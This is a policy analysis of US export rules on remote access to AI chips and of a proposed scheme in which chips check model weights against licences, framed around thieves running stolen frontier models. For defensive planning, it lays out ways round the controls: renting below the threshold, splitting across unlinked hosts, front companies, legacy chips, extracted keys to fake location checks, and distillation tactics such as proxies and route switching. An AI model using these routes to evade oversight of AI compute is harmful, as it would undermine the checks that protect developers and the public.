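For years, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but generally not their remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The bureau concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent access to them in another country.

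Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. An exporter therefore needs a license to send these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Japan.

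The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the same headquarters test to renters. The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule is now in force, and the department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

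Suppose a data center in Osaka wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent half of them to a Chinese company. An exporter who knows about the plan needs a license, and the bureau decides these applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the exporter can't avoid the license requirement simply by not asking.

If the data center buys the chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to the Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs the license. Data centers that provided such services before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also makes contestable claims about whether some of these earlier services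 were legal.

The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. The bureau says it exempts them because they don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips in Osaka to run its product recommendations.

The rule separately requires a license for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this license if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

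### How many chips reach the threshold

The remote-access requirement applies above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest result counts. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 give 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, which comes to 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. A host could therefore rent out up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a license under this rule.

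The table's figures for the other chips rely on NVIDIA's published speeds in the same way. The remaining row comes from Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), which describes a January 2026 rule that eased the review of chip exports to China for chips below 21,000 TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold |
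|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Upper limit for eased review to China | | 21,000 | 571 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

NVIDIA says its next generation of chips, Rubin, will perform 35,000 to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, depending on the type of work. At those speeds, 60 to 85 chips would use up the allowance.

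The threshold of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second restricts training much more than running a finished model. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 4.2 years even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. But the 757 H100s that fit within the threshold could run 47 copies of a stolen model that needs 16 H100s per copy.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s in each of two linked data centers has 15.8 million TPP and triggers the license requirement, but if it rents them from two unconnected hosts, each provides 7.9 million and stays below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's wording suggests that a host must add up the computing power it provides to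 all its customers from the listed countries. In that case, a thief's 16 chips could push a large host over the limit, but the host would still learn nothing about the model running on those chips.

### What a host has to find out about its customers

The rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them, directly or indirectly. The bureau's summary of the rule mentions no duty to inspect customers' workloads or weights. However, a host needs to know something about the workload if a customer relies on the exception for recommender systems, since a thief could describe a stolen language model as one. Attestation could support this existing rule by showing that the chips had started an approved recommendation program.

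Earlier guidance also focused on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat a cloud company as a warning sign if it can't affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* adds that exporters should look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That figure is much higher than the new threshold. NVIDIA rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed for 758 H100s would draw just under one megawatt.

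The January 2026 rule on exports to China has stricter conditions. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the company that receives the chips must check its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. The applicant must list remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the application. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* also lists a volume limit, under which the exported chips' total TPP may not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

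None of these checks would identify a stolen model. A thief with no ties to a listed country would pass the headquarters test without lying, and a thief from China could rent through a front company whose real owner is hard to trace. A weight check wouldn't depend on the renter's identity. The two approaches could work together, because a known customer is easier to punish if the chips it rents are later found running stolen weights.

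### The control on model weights that never took effect

The US government briefly had a rule about model weights themselves. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added weights to the list of controlled exports under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, a code that tells exporters which restrictions apply. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers haven't published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

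This control would have required a developer to get a license before sending a covered model's weights to a foreign data center. It would not have required the chips there to check anything. A thief who copied the weights abroad would also have violated the control, but the chips would still have run the model.

Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the remote-access rule removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091, so US export rules no longer have a classification written for AI model weights.

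A licensing authority could reuse parts of the definition. The threshold of 10^26 operations would limit protection to a small number of very large models, and the exclusion of published weights would exempt users of open models. But a thief may want a smaller model that falls below the threshold, such as one trained to imitate the developer's largest model at a lower running cost. The authority also couldn't determine training computation from a weight file, so it would have to rely on the developer's records.

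The bureau abandoned the rule four months after publishing it, which is another reason for caution. Data centers keep their chips for years, so a host that redesigned its service around weight licenses would be left with the cost if the next administration dropped them.

### Location checks and fleet monitoring

Congress has considered requiring a security function in exported chips, but to track their location rather than to limit which model weights they run. Before advanced chips could leave the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them to have a way of verifying their location. The Senate version, as introduced, allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere it wasn't supposed to be. The sponsors want to catch chips that are sold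 to a buyer in one country and smuggled into another.

A chip could prove its rough location by quickly sending a signed reply to a server's message. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server in Tokyo gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the signal can have traveled at most 1,000 kilometers each way, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen, almost 3,000 kilometers away. Like attestation, this method requires the chip's signing key to stay secret. Someone who had extracted the key could reply from a computer in Tokyo while the chip was in China.

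The chip industry opposes the bill. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warns that rushing such features into law could damage trust in American chips. The same objection would apply more strongly to weight licensing, because finding and checking a terabyte of weights that a renter may be hiding is far harder than timing a signed reply.

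NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is optional software for data center operators. It collects data such as each GPU's power use, temperature and workload level, and shows the operator the condition of its GPUs at each site. An honest host could use it to find missing chips or notice a customer whose usage has changed sharply. It doesn't identify the model weights running on a GPU, and a host helping a thief could leave it off the relevant servers.

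Location checks and fleet monitoring would do little against the rental route, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be and appears to be doing ordinary work. They could still help track chips under a weight-licensing scheme. A chip that left its approved data center would lose its license, and GPUs that drew power without sending attestations would prompt an inspection.

### A weight check as a condition of the chip license

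The simplest legal route would probably be to make the weight check a condition of the chips' export license. The bureau already sets conditions on how recipients handle remote users, and the January 2026 rule requires an independent technical test. A future license could, for instance, require the host to run only approved serving programs and to send attestations to a named verifier. The testing laboratory could confirm before shipment that the chips support these requirements.

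Such a condition would apply only to exports that need a license. Most sales to the Osaka data center wouldn't need one, unless the exporter knew of large customers from the listed countries. The condition also wouldn't cover chips that American cloud companies send to their own data centers in Malaysia or Singapore under the exclusion for American firms. It would apply to new chips. The bureau might try to extend it to chips already abroad, as it did with the remote-access rule, but many of those are legacy chips without the necessary features.

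Someone would have to decide which weights count as licensed. A government agency, the chipmaker or the model's owner could issue the licenses, but each lacks something the others have.

A government can require every host and chipmaker under its jurisdiction to take part in the scheme, and can fine or prosecute those who cheat. But the bureau decides license applications one at a time, which would be impractical for an allowlist that might gain 2,500 models a day. Foreign governments might also object to an American agency being able to switch off their companies' models, as China's questions about the H20 suggest.

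NVIDIA could start sooner, because it already signs its GPUs' firmware and checks their attestations. But it has no special knowledge of who owns a model and no duty to be neutral. Its revenue comes from selling chips, so every license it refused would annoy a customer, and hosts could switch to a competitor whose chips don't check weights. Issuing licenses would also give a company that dominates the AI chip market a say over which AI developers may operate, and competition authorities might not accept that.

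A model's developer knows best who may run it, and could sign a license that lists the weights, the customer, the chips and an end date, much as it now sets the policy for releasing a decryption key. This would work well for honest customers, but a thief could just as easily sign a license for an altered copy, so someone else would have to check the claim of ownership.

Owners could sign licenses for their own models, the chip's firmware or an approved serving program could check the signatures, and a registry could decide whose signatures count and settle disputes. The government would require hosts to take part but wouldn't need to see each model. Several countries could set up the registry jointly, which would make it harder for one of them to switch off another's services, but the registry would respond more slowly to a theft.

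### Open models and private fine-tunes

Published models need a standing permission that covers everyone. The registry could list the hash of each published version once, and nobody would have to apply to run it. The registry should accept a public model only from a publisher who can show a right to release it, so that thieves cannot license a stolen model by uploading it. If the true owner later proves that the publisher had no such right, the registry should remove the entry. By then thousands of innocent people might be using the model, and they would need time to move to another.

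For private fine-tunes, the main drawback would be the wait for approval. The hospital in Nairobi may want to use a new version of its model the day it finishes training. One solution is a provisional license. The hospital names the public model it started from and submits the new hash, and the chips accept the model at once while the registry runs a fingerprint comparison. If the registry finds no match, the license becomes permanent. If the hospital had trained on attested machines, the signed record of the fine-tuning could replace the comparison.

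If the comparison took two days, a thief could also run each newly altered copy of a stolen model for two days before the registry refused it. The registry could limit how many provisional licenses a new customer may hold, or require an identified company to take responsibility for each one. The customer checks in existing export law would be useful here.

### Appeals and revocation

The hospital may receive a notice that its model matches a stolen one. The law would need a rule for whether the model can keep running while the match is investigated, and that rule should depend on the evidence. An exact match with a stolen file would justify stopping the model immediately, unless the owner had licensed it to the hospital. A fingerprint score slightly above the threshold wouldn't, because both models could descend from the same public model. The hospital would also need the right to see the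 grounds for the decision and to have an independent laboratory repeat the test.

Current US export law is a poor model for weight licensing. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies, because Congress wanted the executive to act quickly on national security. The Commerce Department also cited the act when it skipped advance comments on the remote-access rule. If a false match shut down a Kenyan hospital's chips, the hospital would have to rely largely on the agency's willingness to reconsider. A statute for weight licensing could set a deadline for decisions, send appeals to somebody outside the agency and provide compensation for wrongful shutdowns.

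The law would also have to set how long a license lasts, because shorter licenses would stop a thief sooner but cause more outages when the registry fails. It should limit the grounds for revocation too, because an authority that may revoke a license for any foreign policy reason has much more power over a foreign hospital than one that may revoke it only for theft.

### The host country's consent

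The United States can impose conditions on American chips abroad without asking the host country, as it does in the remote-access rule. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it is considering responding with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Governments that depend on American chips have strong reasons to cooperate.

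Pressure of this kind may produce signed forms, but weight attestation also needs inspections and records from abroad. Seals on servers protect the signing keys only if somebody inspects the seals, and foreign inspectors can't enter a data center in Dubai without the United Arab Emirates' permission. Local law might also forbid the host from sending an American agency records about its customers. An agreement between the two governments could settle who inspects, what data leave the country and which court hears the hospital's appeal. It could also let the host country run its own verifier, which would make the scheme easier to accept but leave the United States dependent on that country's honesty.

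A country that wants the stolen model to run wouldn't sign, or would sign and then warn the host before each inspection. The American government could stop further chip exports once it found out, but chips already in the country would keep working unless they needed new licenses to operate.

### Penalties for renters, hosts and chipmakers

Deliberate violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty, which doesn't require intent, is $300,000 (adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A host that rents out 16 H100s at $3 an hour each earns $34,560 in a month. The fixed amount would apply to that rental, and it is almost nine times what the host earned. That should make an ordinary cloud company careful, but it wouldn't deter an intelligence service that expects a stolen model to be worth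 billions.

The law would have to set different penalties and duties for renters, hosts, chipmakers and model owners. A renter who knowingly ran stolen weights, or a host that forged attestations for one, should face the heaviest penalties. A host that followed the required checks and was deceived should face none, since hosts would otherwise refuse small or unfamiliar customers like the hospital. The law would also need to make chipmakers fix flaws in the check within a set time, because a host cannot fix firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. Model owners should have to report thefts promptly and truthfully, because a late report leaves the registry without an entry to match against, and a false one could be used to shut down a competitor.

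## How much of the rental route the approach would close

A weight check protects a developer only if the thief can't easily find chips without one. A stolen model with a trillion parameters fits on one or two rented servers, and millions of existing chips don't check weights. The check would help most against thieves who rent from honest hosts, and could make it harder to offer a stolen model to millions of people.

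### How many chips one copy needs

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about one trillion parameters, so it is a good stand-in for a stolen model of that size. The number of chips that can hold one copy is

*N* = (*P* × *b* + *W*) / *M*, rounded up,

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes per parameter, *W* the working memory and *M* the memory on each chip.

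At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The working memory holds temporary results and a record of the text in each conversation, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again for every new token. Kimi K2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token. If the thief sets aside 80 gigabytes for temporary results and 20 for text, the model can handle 28 conversations of 10,000 tokens at once.

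| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy at 1 byte per parameter | Chips for one copy at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 14 | 8 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 5 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 288 GB | 4 | 3 |

Hosts usually rent out these chips in servers of eight, so a thief who needs 14 H100s would rent 16. A single server of eight B300s could hold two copies of the weights.

Serving more people at once takes more memory for text. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 200 gigabytes for text after the weights and temporary results, enough for about 280 simultaneous conversations. The 757 H100s within the export threshold could handle about 13,000. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because the chips may become too slow before their memory is full, and some serving software stores the same text on several chips.

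Most users of a chat service are inactive at any given moment, so the number of customers could be much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Roughly half of it served around a billion users, or about 1,150 users per H100. At that rate, 16 H100s could serve 18,000 people and 757 could serve 870,000. But a thief would serve fewer if the customers were heavy users or the model was larger than the ones most of OpenAI's customers use.

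Some uses of a stolen model need no customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 pays for 16 H100s (two servers) for 21 hours. A thief with a stronger stolen model might do a lot of damage with two servers in a month.

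The export threshold doesn't address rentals this small. The rule, as quoted by Johnson, is meant to hinder the training of advanced models, which takes far more chips. The threshold also allows more inference as chips improve, because it counts only operations per second. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If a host's chips improved at the average rate, the same threshold would allow almost 80 percent more of this work than a year earlier.

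### How many chips would lack the check

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e), so a chip that performs 8-bit operations 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total sold grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026.

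*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centers represent about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. As a rough check, that implies a world total of 44 million H100e, compared with 34 million in this projection for the same month. Some of those data centers are still under construction, so 44 million is probably too high.

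All of these would be legacy chips, because no chip sold today checks weights against a license. The table shows what share they would make up if every new chip carried the check from January 2027 or from January 2029. The later date is optimistic too, since Petrie and Aarne expect even new firmware to take two to four years. In the first row, sales keep growing at the current rate. In the second, they grow more slowly, and in the third, they stay at their 2026 level of about 30 million H100e.

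| Yearly change in sales | Legacy share at end of 2028 (check from 2027) | Legacy share at end of 2031 (check from 2027) | Legacy share at end of 2031 (check from 2029) | Legacy stock (check from 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16% | 1% | 6% | 310 million H100e |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 8% | 25% | 160 million H100e |
| No change | 45% | 25% | 55% | 110 million H100e |

If the approach starts in 2027, the legacy stock is 50 million H100e in every row. Sales would have to reach almost 100 times their 2026 level for the first row to hold until 2031, so the lower rows may be more realistic.

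Even a 1 percent share for legacy chips would leave a thief many chips to choose from. Fifty million H100 equivalents (H100e) could run about three million copies of a model that needs 16 H100s. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because newer chips each count as more than one H100e. If the average legacy chip equals 2.5 H100s, there would be 20 million legacy chips.

The table leaves out retirements. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, and that retirements have little effect on the total while sales grow so fast. Retirements would matter more for the legacy stock, which stops growing once the check is introduced. If owners scrapped half of that stock by 2031, 25 million H100e would remain.

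Most of these chips are outside the countries that worry American officials. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The other 18 percent would be 9 million of the projected 50 million H100e. A thief who wanted to run a service as large as OpenAI's would need almost a tenth of that for inference. That much would be hard to rent unnoticed, but a thief who needs only 16 H100s could easily avoid notice.

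Firmware updates could add a check to some legacy chips, but each chipmaker would have to write its own update, and the chips' owners would have to install it. NVIDIA's cooperation wouldn't cover Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which manufactures them, shipped roughly 800,000 in one quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents (You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

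An honest host could take the simpler option of no longer renting out its legacy chips as bare machines and running approved models on them itself. This would require no new hardware, but renters could no longer install their own software.

### What Chinese companies already rent abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained models in offshore data centers before the November 2026 rule restricted such rentals. TechSpot quotes a data center executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. Moonshot reportedly looked for NVIDIA chips in Europe, mainly for inference (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). After Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to these rentals, a US agency began to map them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

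The most detailed evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government has sanctioned over the risk that it would divert NVIDIA chips to China. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in agreements from 2024 and 2025. The records repeatedly list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as a customer for computing services. They also list an order by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary for 2,362 servers with H100s. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 18,896 H100s, 25 times the new threshold.

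The $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure completed sales. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether the parties obtained any licenses they needed. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that The New York Times separately traced how Megaspeed ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called this "groundless".

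Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent in total. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate of 1 million for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, made before the new rule. A thief's 16 chips would be one part in 42,000 of even the lowest figure.

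These companies mostly seem to have been ordinary customers training and running their own models. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, also offer DeepSeek's latest model to the public, according to Bresnick (2026), *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. These providers don't need stolen weights to do so, and an allowlist would have to admit models like it.

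None of these reports describes a thief running stolen weights on rented chips, and there seems to be no public record of one doing so. The reports show that the rental route is open and that companies use it on a large scale, but we can only guess whether thieves would choose it.

### A criminal renting two servers

Suppose a criminal group with no ties to a listed country steals a trillion-parameter model and rents 16 H100s for a month, at a cost of about $35,000. Current export law wouldn't require the host to get a license for the rental.

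Attestation would probably make the biggest difference on the rental route. The host is honest, so the group can't open the server or leave chips out of the scheme. If the chips accept only models on an allowlist, the stolen model won't run unless the group finds a flaw in the software or gets an altered copy approved. A blocklist would be much weaker, because a slightly altered copy would get past it.

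The license check would also catch a thief who rented chips through a stolen account, because the weights would still be unlicensed. An identity check might miss the thief, since the account would belong to a customer the host already trusted. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who take over other people's cloud and AI accounts, leaving the victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

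The group could move to a host with legacy chips. It could also buy a server, which may be legal where it operates, or use a published model such as GLM 5.3, which already attacks browsers well enough to be dangerous. Or it could use stolen accounts to query a developer's best models directly, but the developer's safeguards would still apply, and the developer could close the accounts.

Each of these alternatives has drawbacks for the group. Any published model may be much worse than the stolen one, and buying a server takes money and leaves a record of the sale. Attestation at honest hosts would therefore be worthwhile against small criminal groups, but only once legacy hosts had become hard to find. Until then, the group would look for a legacy host and rent there.

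### A company renting through a front

A Chinese company could set up a firm in Dubai to rent 1,600 H100s, enough to run 100 copies of a stolen model. The new export rule requires a license for this rental, but the host has to find out who really owns the firm. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that NVIDIA now holds its overseas cloud partners to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, but a front company that passed as local would count toward that quota.

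A weight check adds something that neither rule provides, because it doesn't depend on the owner's identity. It also works better on a rental of this size than on a small one, because few hosts would have 1,600 legacy chips free for an unfamiliar customer, and splitting the order among 20 hosts would give investigators 20 chances to notice the front.

The company could instead use chips in China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls it indisputable that AI chips are being diverted to China, although nobody knows how many. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove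 it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other likely routes, including purchases by universities.

Several reports from November 2026 describe restricted chips already at work in China:

- Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) says that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder.
- Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300s inside China, according to documents described by Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, 32 servers could hold 64 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

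The security firm Lava also says it found 32 B300s linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company (Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*).

Smuggled chips are expensive. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack has risen to $2.8 million. A company that already has smuggled chips would have to take them off other work to run a stolen model. Closing the rental route would therefore raise the company's costs and limit the size of its service, but probably wouldn't stop it from running a few copies.

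Offline licensing could disable smuggled chips, and location checks could help find them. CSET recommends that one body keep a register of where every chip should be, even after it changes hands several times, and that inspectors follow up when a chip fails to reply. A weight-licensing authority could use the same register to see which chips should be sending attestations. But CSET warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked.

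### A government with a host's help

Suppose an intelligence service steals the model and a host in a friendly country agrees to run it. If the host owns 18,896 H100s, like those in Megaspeed's records, running one copy would take 16 of them, or one chip in 1,181.

On its own, attestation adds little here. The host could forge reports with extracted keys, run the model on legacy chips or leave two servers out of the scheme. If an authority noticed from delivery records that 16 chips were missing, the host could say they were broken.

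The scheme would be more useful against a large operation. To run 100 copies, the host would have to hide 1,600 chips, or 8.5 percent of its stock. That many faults would look odd, and the electricity bill would show that the chips were in use. More employees would also have to keep the secret. A host that depends on American suppliers might refuse to risk its future deliveries to run 100 copies, though it might take that risk for one.

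The government in this case also has more patience and money than a criminal group. If the model would help it break into foreign networks, it may want only one copy. The rental route would then stay open unless inspectors could enter the data center and the host's government supported them.

### A government with its own chips

China can run a stolen model without renting anything. If 10 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 went to China, it had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, enough to run about 125,000 copies of the model. None of these chips would have to accept an American license check, and Chinese manufacturers have no reason to add one.

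China's own production is small by comparison. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, while the United States produces 6.89 million. At four B300s per copy, even the lower figure would be enough for about 15,000 copies. This is a rough guide, because the estimate measures computing power, while the number of chips needed per copy depends on memory.

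China would gain far more from renting if it wanted to offer the stolen model to hundreds of millions of people or use it to speed up its research. With 2 million H100e at home and between 670,000 and 9 million rented abroad, rented chips could make up from a quarter to four-fifths of Chinese companies' computing power. Losing access to all of them would hurt, but a weight check would block only stolen models. Chinese companies could run their own models on the rented chips, where the law allowed it, and the stolen one at home.

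Attestation would therefore hardly limit what a state with its own chips can do with a stolen model. It might have a small effect if the state had no spare chips and had to pay more for smuggled ones.

### Getting the model's abilities without its weights

A thief who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through an account registered abroad. The model runs only on its owner's approved chips, so a weight check would not detect this resale.

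Distillation goes further, because the customer ends up with a new model. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that distillation is now central to how these companies develop AI, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

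The advisory describes how the companies get the data:

1. They send requests through the developers' own interfaces, through cloud providers, and through services that combine many models and hide details about the user. They also use proxies called transfer stations to get around bans on Chinese customers.
2. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of engineers.
3. If a developer blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another.
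4. They collect the models' answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. They also test the quality of the data, in case the developer has deliberately made it worse.

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share information with cloud providers and each other. These measures all apply to the service that sells the answers. A license check on the chips wouldn't help, because the distiller could truthfully register the student model as new.

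Distillation has advantages over theft for a company, which doesn't have to break into a developer's network and can sell the resulting model openly. If stolen weights became harder to run, some companies would probably put more effort into distillation, so the developer's service would need better protection as well.

But distillation isn't a complete substitute for stealing the weights. The student may be worse than its teacher, and training it takes chips and engineers. A company also can't distill a model that the developer keeps for internal use, because it can't query it. To get that model, a thief would have to steal the weights and then find somewhere to run them.
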